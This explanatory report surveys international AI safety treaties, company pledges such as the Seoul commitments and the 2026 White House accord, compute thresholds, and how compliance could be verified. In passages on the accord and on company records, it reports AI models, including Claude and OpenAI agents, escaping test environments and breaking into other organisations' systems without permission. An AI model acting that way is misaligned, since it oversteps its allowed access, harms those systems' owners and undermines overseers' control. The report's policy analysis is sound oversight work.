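# International AI safety treaties: joint commitments by governments and companies, and how compliance could be verified

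## Who is bound by an international AI agreement?

In an international AI safety agreement, governments accept common limits or duties for developing and using advanced artificial intelligence. These agreements usually cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of those models, so governments that want to limit the technology have to constrain firms that do not themselves join treaties.

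*AI Regulation Globally* (2026), by the law firm RPC, lists one main legally binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, along with a series of summit declarations and voluntary promises by companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for stronger agreements, reports that many researchers think this is too little for a technology they regard as high-risk. It gives three reasons for acting internationally: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, harm from AI crosses borders, and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

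The risks fall into three groups, and the people whose conduct matters differ for each. Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons, and it usually involves a customer or a thief. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, which could begin inside a developer's own data centre. Some experts believe loss of control could end in human extinction, while others doubt that this is likely or near. Conflict between states covers the harm that can result when governments competing over AI cut corners on safety or see a rival's lead as a military threat. Only governments can promise one another not to race.

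### Five kinds of commitment

| Kind of text | Whom it binds | Who can complain of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | The states that have accepted it | The other parties, under international law |
| Political declaration between states | No one in law | The other governments, through diplomacy |
| National law | Companies and people within the state's jurisdiction | Regulators and prosecutors, and private people where the law allows it |
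| Company's voluntary commitment | No one in law | Customers, staff, journalists and governments, in public |
| Text signed by a government and companies | Both sides if it is a contract, no one in law if it is only a pledge | The other side, in court under a contract, otherwise only in public |

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out most of the rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. A party is a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. Signing is often not enough to make a state a party, because many treaties also require ratification, a later formal act of consent. Until then, a signatory must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Once the treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in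 good faith. Other states have no obligations under it unless they agree, although a rule can separately become binding on them as international custom. A frontier AI treaty without China or the United States would therefore not cover some of the most important developers.

Declarations look similar to treaties and often carry the same signatures. Governments often choose the word "declaration" because they want to state aspirations without creating obligations, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. But a declaration can still be a treaty. The 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong was one, because the two governments intended it to be.

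An agreement's verbs are a clue to whether it is meant to be legally binding. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators who want no legal obligation to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" and to write "should" or "intend to" instead. It also recommends "participants" over "parties". Such a document may still carry significant moral or political weight, and the guidance cautions that other countries' practice may differ.

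National law binds a company whether or not it implements a treaty. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act. Some official acts don't bind companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to AI models, but the 30-day review was voluntary, as Semafor reported in *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

A company's own promise is not legally binding by itself, and the language around these promises tends to be political. When seven technology companies pledged in 2026 that new data centres would not raise household electricity prices, one speaker called them "accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people" (White House, *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, 2026). Neither the president nor the public can enforce that kind of accountability in court. A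 promise can become legally binding if the parties write it into a contract, as companies sometimes do with human rights standards for their suppliers.

Texts that governments and companies sign together are the easiest to misread. Six AI companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A president's signature does not make such a text a treaty, because no other state is a party to it.

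### Why companies do not join treaties

Under international law, treaties can be made only by states and by international organisations to which states have given that power. The Vienna Convention does not govern agreements between states and "other subjects of international law", though it does not deny them legal force. Whether a company counts as such a subject is a separate question.

In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952), the International Court of Justice considered whether a contract between a government and a company could also be a treaty. Iran had signed a concession with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1933, after the League of Nations mediated a dispute between Iran and Britain. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain took up the company's cause and argued, among other things, that the concession was both a contract with the company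 and a treaty between the two governments. The court rejected that argument despite the League's mediation, and found by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction. Because Britain was not a party to the contract, Iran could not claim from Britain what the company owed, and Britain could not claim for itself what Iran owed the company.

The same reasoning should hold for AI. If the US government signed a binding contract with OpenAI about safety testing, China would gain no right to complain if OpenAI skipped a test. Such a contract might be very useful domestically, but it would not reassure a rival unless the United States also had an obligation to that rival.

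States have another reason to prefer treaties with one another. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a party cannot use its internal law to excuse failing to perform a treaty. A government is therefore still in breach if its legislature refuses to pass the necessary AI law. A company could not make a comparable promise, because it operates under laws that its government can change.

### From treaty to company

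Treaties usually reach companies indirectly. The state passes a law to meet its treaty duty, and a regulator applies that law to companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets this out unusually clearly in *Article VII National Implementation Measures* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and must back the prohibition with criminal law. It must also set up a national authority to deal with the treaty organisation and the other parties, and tell the organisation what laws it has passed.

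Suppose an AI treaty requires each party to ensure that nobody trains a model above a certain size without a licence. The national legislature makes unlicensed training an offence and gives a regulator the power to issue licences and demand records. If a company secretly trains a large model without a licence, it has broken national law, and its own government can prosecute it. Foreign governments normally cannot pursue the company under the treaty and have to complain to its government instead.

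Whether that government has broken the treaty depends on the wording. A duty to pass and enforce a law is easier to meet than a duty to ensure that the forbidden act never happens. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to pass and enforce a law against banned activity by private parties anywhere on its territory, and not to permit such activity in any place under its control.

The convention's duty to apply criminal law abroad covers a state's individual nationals but not its companies. If an AI treaty copied this clause, a US company's data centre in another country would fall mainly under the host state's law, and the treaty might not cover it at all if the host had not joined. Drafters could close this gap by requiring states to regulate their companies' conduct abroad, but the treaty would have to include that requirement explicitly.

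A treaty can subject companies to oversight by an international body as well as a national regulator. Chemical plants that handle listed substances are subject to controls and reporting under national law and to inspection by the treaty's own organisation, according to *Information About the Convention* by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspectors' right to enter a private plant still comes from the state's agreement to admit them.

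A treaty can also give each government more freedom in how it regulates companies. The Council of Europe's AI convention, in the text reproduced by the Council of the European Union (2024), requires parties to address risks from private companies but lets each party declare how it will do so. Human rights treaties similarly rely on states to pass and enforce laws, and generally place no direct legal duties on companies, according to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions About the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014). The rules of armed conflict are one exception in international law, because they also impose obligations on private actors, including companies.

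### How a company makes a frontier model

A rule at the end of this chain has to apply to something a company does. AI development starts with chips built for training and running AI models. A handful of firms design the leading chips, and even fewer can manufacture them, so governments can license exports or require sellers to record who buys them. The developer, or a cloud company that rents out computers, then installs the chips in a data centre with fast connections between them and a large supply of electricity and cooling. A rule could require the owner to report the site and the number of chips.

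The training run comes next. Thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until the model predicts its training data well. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions, solve problems and carry out tasks. A treaty could require a licence before a large run begins, or forbid runs above a certain size.

Developers test models during and after training, partly to find dangerous abilities such as hacking. A rule could require particular tests and make the next step depend on the results. This is difficult because small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score considerably. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, for the view that such tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. It is fairly reassuring when a model fails a test of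 dangerous ability, but a pass does not prove that the model is dangerous, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

Companies usually use a new model internally before releasing it, for instance to write software or to help with research on the next model. They later release it either through an app or online service they control or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Publishing the weights is practically irreversible, since the company cannot recall the copies.

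Governments have so far paid much attention to testing models just before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US officials evaluate new models before the public could use them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Such a check can catch some forms of misuse in time, but it comes too late to prevent an accident during internal use, and it never happens if the company doesn't release the model.

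### Compute and thresholds

Many proposals focus on the training run because it uses compute, a physical resource that outsiders can, in principle, count. Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. They describe a chip's speed in FLOP per second and a training run's size in total FLOP.

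Take a chip with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second (a one followed by fifteen zeros), roughly that of Nvidia's H100 in the number format common in training. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40% of top speed. For 10,000 chips running for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the total is:

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2,600,000 ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

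A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act places general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a category of "systemic risk". An order by President Biden, since revoked, required US developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100 chips a month. Proposals for international agreements tend to set lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found suggestions from 10<sup>25</sup> down to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and a single H100 could reach the lowest of these in a month. Lowering the threshold from the top of that range to the bottom would extend a rule from a small number of large data centres to a great many universities and small firms.

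Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

The case for such thresholds is that more training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can pose greater risks. Even supporters treat the threshold only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. The link between compute and capability is an observed pattern that might not hold. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate guide to capability over time, and some researchers would revise it as often as every couple of months. There is also disagreement about whether to count only the compute used for initial training or to include later improvements and the compute a model uses while answering. Alternatives such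 as measured capability are more directly related to risk, but they are harder to predict before training starts.

### Verification and enforcement

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state or company keeps its commitments. Enforcement is what others do to prevent, stop or penalise a breach. An agreement can have one without the other. The White House accord calls for outside evaluators, which is a form of verification, but attaches no legal penalty to a bad report. A law with large fines for secret training runs would lack verification if no official could find the runs.

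Compliance with an AI treaty is checked at two levels. A national regulator checks the company and can punish it under national law. The other parties to the treaty check the state, including whether its regulator is doing its job. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) addresses this second level. It defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying, and argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on verifiability.

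The default means of enforcing a treaty between states are weak. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a serious breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend or end the treaty. This makes sense for a trade deal, because the violator loses the benefits, but suspending a treaty that limits dangerous AI training would free the other parties to do that training too. Suspension is also slow. A party must normally notify the others and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency, while the training run in the calculation above took one month. Parties can write faster and more suitable responses into the treaty itself, and an AI treaty would probably need them.

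## What have AI companies promised governments, and have they kept it?

Most of the safety promises AI companies have made to governments are voluntary. Governments began collecting them in 2023, when hardly any country had a law on general-purpose AI. The promises vary widely in how specific they are and in who, if anyone, checks whether companies keep them.

| Promise | Companies | Main content | Who was to check |
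| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15, then 16 | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust | Nobody in particular |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 16, then 20 | Publish a safety framework, and hold back models whose risks are too high | Mainly the company itself |
| Pre-release review, August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others | Let the US government examine new models for up to 30 days | US officials |
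| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor hired by the company, and its own board |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 President Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce the first set of promises, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

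The companies made eight promises. They would have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal employees, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four promises concerned public trust. The companies would help people recognise AI-generated content, report what each model can and cannot do, research harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

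The July text covered only future models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore have kept releasing new models that the promises didn't cover. In September the White House changed the threshold, so that the promises covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. President Trump's revocation of Biden's order on AI did not undo the companies' promises.

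The White House set up no mechanism to monitor what companies did about their voluntary commitments or to tell the public about it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this a key design flaw. The commitments were also worded too loosely to settle whether a company had kept them. For example, companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", and a company with a two-person team could say that it had done so.

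### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further on one important point. Sixteen companies signed them at the AI summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The group was more international than the one in Washington and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

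Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider a risk intolerable. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

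That last promise is the most demanding in any of the four texts, but it leaves companies a lot of latitude because each chooses its own thresholds and can rewrite its framework later. The companies agreed to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information. They also agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing their models. But no outside body was responsible for judging whether a company had kept its commitments.

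By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. That is a majority of the twenty signatories, ten months after the deadline.

Governments put less emphasis on safety at later summits. The declaration from the first summit, held in Britain in 2023, concentrated on safety and fair access. The New Delhi Declaration of 2026 stresses "industry-led voluntary measures," security, and policies that enable innovation, MeriTalk reported. Such wording endorses voluntary promises in general without specifying what any company should promise.

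### Government review before release

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a framework for the voluntary 30-day reviews that President Trump had ordered in June. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that a mix of administration officials, rather than one agency, will run the reviews. Unlike the 2023 commitments, the framework provides for reviewers who can examine the models themselves.

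The administration does not plan to publish the framework. According to Nolan's sources, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out models with openly published weights, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Outsiders who don't know which models the framework covers can't tell whether a company has skipped a review.

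The reviews could affect a company's internal use of a model as well as its public release. While the government examines the model, the company may reportedly have to limit its own employees' access to it. The limits would last a month but apply only late in the process, because officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign in 2023, are not among the signatories. The accord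 is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

The wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asks each company for four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
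- An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the line about hacking to recent incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed broadly similar incidents.

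The accord is more concrete than most of the 2023 commitments, because a company either has or has not hired an auditor. It covers training as well as release, so it applies while a model exists only inside the company. It is much less clear what the auditor will look for, because the accord does not say how good the controls must be. None of its four points requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, which go to the company's own board.

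The White House announced no enforcement mechanism either, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump told reporters that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving consumers and so might have a role if a company lied about its audits.

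Oversight has since passed to a task force that the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. When it began work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

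The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027.

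The board committee's deadline is less firm. Companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The deadline for companies to hire auditors falls a month before the deadline for having minimum standards for those auditors to apply. Each company sets its own standards, so there may be six different sets. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which could narrow the differences. In early December the first deadline was still weeks away, so there was no record of compliance to judge.

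### The argument over self-policing

The administration's case for a voluntary accord is largely practical. Trump argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders find it very hard to get into them, and he praised the companies for policing themselves. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) also quotes him as saying, "They're going to be policing each other." Companies can also change their own rules as fast as the models change. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had already made the legislative ideas in an earlier congressional report obsolete, and that consensus in Congress was elusive.

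Supporters can also point out that the accord does not rule out legislation. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions unanswered. Wang and colleagues, who are generally critical of voluntary commitments, accept that such commitments let companies try different methods and can align practices across countries with different legal systems.

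Critics mainly object that the companies are assessing themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. Amodei, one of the signatories, was also cautious, saying after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

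The public seems to side with the critics. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, about 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The article also reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation is a reason to want a checker who is independent of both OpenAI and the administration, though it doesn't show that the administration will treat OpenAI leniently.

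Trump's argument about complexity is weaker than it looks, because the accord's third layer of control relies on an external auditor. If no outsider can get into a frontier model and understand it, that layer is worth little, and if a competent auditor can, so could a competent government inspector. The argument about speed is better, because legislatures are slow and a company can hire an auditor within weeks.

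The administration also had the legal power to compel AI companies. In June 2026, within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security under export-control rules. Officials were evidently willing to use compulsion to stop a release, but chose not to use it for audits.

August's secret review framework drew criticism from supporters of both stricter and lighter regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge, where the public could see and question its decisions. Secrecy is a problem for both sides because outsiders can't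 tell whether the reviews are too weak or too burdensome.

### How researchers have scored the promises

Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. The promise to protect model weights, for instance, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. They then searched the documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

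The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon took the top six places. They are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and all had signed in the first round. On six of the eight promises, at least one company scored full marks.

The companies scored by far the lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned about eight of the 48 points available to all 16 companies.

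These scores measure published evidence, but the companies had promised to publish only some of it, and public reporting was only one of the eight commitments. A company that protects its model weights very well might reasonably publish nothing about it, because details of how it catches disloyal employees could help them avoid detection. Several of the companies that scored zero also do little model development and have few weights to protect. The 17% may therefore mean that companies neglected security, that they kept quiet about it, or that the promise was a poor fit for them, and the scoring method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

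The scores can also overstate compliance. A company earns the point for red-teaming if its documents show red-teaming, however rushed the work was. In September 2026 The New York Times, citing internal emails, reported that OpenAI did not heed staff warnings about the security of its models months before its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. The emails do not contradict OpenAI's score, which covers an earlier period, but they concern the sort of conduct that a search of company documents would miss.

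A December 2025 study of the Seoul frameworks measured the quality of their text. It assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

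Anthropic's score of 34% rates the content of its framework, not whether the company followed it. Some of the shortfall may be natural in a field this young, since aviation has had decades to develop its rules. But a company that combined the best existing practice from each of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the field's youth doesn't explain the whole shortfall. The researchers also found many of the commitments so vague that an outsider could not determine whether the company had kept them. This is probably the more serious defect for an international agreement, because better evidence can't settle whether someone kept a promise with no clear meaning.

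The most recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), relies on expert judgement. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The evidence included public documents, test results and survey answers from five of the companies. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators within each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

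Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping control of AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. No company did better than a D+ in that area.

The index comes closer to assessing conduct than the other two studies, because it considers safety incidents, the treatment of whistleblowers and lobbying as well as documents. It is also the most subjective. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and two of the index's 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised and whether it answered the institute's survey. These two probably make little difference to the ranking, but a C+ is best read as the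 opinion of an informed and fairly demanding panel.

The three assessments used different methods but had similar results. The large American developers do better than most of the others, but even the best have obvious gaps. None of the assessments can show that the promises caused the good behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as much if the White House had never asked. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, about six months after making a commitment, what they did to meet it and what they would not have done without it.

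### Which promises companies kept

Companies have the best record on promises to publish a document or set up a programme. The leading developers publish safety frameworks and test results, and have outsiders test their models. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted, and Meta pays people who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. These measures are useful, fairly cheap for large companies, and good for their reputations. The law now seems to give companies another reason to act, since some published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

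Some companies have clearly failed even in this easy category. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its old name and still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI has a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that breaches its thresholds, which was the most important part of the Seoul promise.

Outsiders don't know whether companies have kept their promises about internal security, because only someone with access to a company's systems and records could establish whether its model weights are safe. The incidents of 2026 are a bad sign, though they mainly involved models breaking out of test environments, and the 2023 promise was about stopping people from stealing weights. Companies did disclose several of these incidents, which is at least in the spirit of their promise to share information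 about risks.

Companies have backed away most from their promise to stop. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach a danger threshold, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Whether it breaks the Seoul commitments is arguable, because they let each company set its own thresholds. A company that relaxes its framework and then follows the relaxed version can claim to have kept its word.

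These promises differ mostly in how far keeping them would set a company back against its rivals. Publishing a framework puts a company at almost no disadvantage, but one that halts a training run on its own may lose its place at the frontier, and another developer may still create the danger it was worried about. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But each set the condition that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time and on terms that everyone can verify. They have not said what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide, and companies cannot settle those questions for China and the United States.

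## What have governments agreed with one another about AI?

Governments have made one broad treaty on AI, which is mainly about human rights. Their other agreements are summit declarations, UN processes and short bilateral promises. None of these agreements gives a foreign government or an international body the right to inspect an AI developer. Governments also have not set the terms of a pause that covers both China and the United States, which only they could do.

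### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The first signatories included the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. RPC summarises the convention's aims as protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Parties must have laws or other measures that keep the use of AI consistent with those aims. These measures must provide for assessing the risks of AI systems and give people a way to challenge a system's use when it seriously affects their rights. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses it finds incompatible with human rights, but the decision is its own. The convention sets no compute threshold and does not require a licence for training.

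The convention's duties are firmest for public authorities and for companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, a party must "address" the risks and file a declaration explaining how. The party can apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can amend its declaration at any time. One party might therefore impose binding duties on a chatbot developer while another relied largely on guidance. The second party's approach would still have to fit the convention's purpose, but that requirement is loose.

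A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. A government could therefore exempt much of its most sensitive AI work, including work that contractors do for it.

For frontier AI, the exemption for research and development may matter more. The convention does not cover systems that are "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run would usually be exempt. It is less clear whether a model counts as available once the developer's own staff start using it, and some of the accidents that worry safety researchers could happen at that stage.

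Each party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public bodies and private companies. Each must also have an independent and impartial domestic oversight mechanism. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. Other governments can see from the reports whether a party has passed a law, but would have trouble finding out whether its regulator was enforcing it.

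The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 and intends to implement it through its AI Act and other existing EU law. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The United States signed under President Biden but seems unlikely to ratify under President Trump, who opposes strong AI regulation.

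### The summit declarations

None of the declarations from the AI summits is legally binding. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to identify risks together and to develop policies based on those risks, which could differ between countries.

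In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, ten countries and the EU promised to cooperate more closely, both between their AI security institutes and through bodies such as the UN. The theme shifted to inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025. Sixty countries signed the closing statement there, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. RPC reports that 92 countries and international organisations backed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

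The later summits still had some value despite their shift away from severe risks, because countries without a frontier developer have good reasons to care about access and economic benefits. But 92 endorsements of broad principles are not evidence that as many governments would accept a limit on training.

No summit appointed anyone to check whether governments kept their promises. Outsiders can easily confirm that a country has created an AI security institute, but they would struggle to show that the country had failed to "cooperate", because the declarations do not define how much cooperation is enough.

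The G7 group of rich democracies took a similar approach in October 2023, when it published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Both built on the 2019 AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which later set up a system for companies to report how they apply the code. Reporting is also voluntary, and the companies write their own answers.

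### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. Their reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. All governments can take part in the dialogue, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The UN scheduled the dialogue's first session for two days in Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in May 2027.

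Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can impose a duty on a state, so there is no compliance to check. The panel may still help treaty negotiators, because governments that distrust one another's experts could find it easier to accept a shared account of what models can do. This depends on the panel getting good information from the companies that build the models.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments at a UN meeting in Geneva decided to begin work on international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They gave experts two years to produce a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but left open whether the text would be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement,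 and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

There are no treaty rules on autonomous weapons yet, and compliance with any future rules could be hard to check because a drone that waits for a human to approve each strike may look identical to one that does not. Even a binding treaty on these weapons would do little about the risks of frontier models in civilian data centres.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

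The agreement between China and the United States is short and vague, but it involves the two countries with the most advanced AI developers. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping first agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed AI during trade negotiations in September, in talks that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid, in-depth and constructive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed at those meetings for a channel for AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

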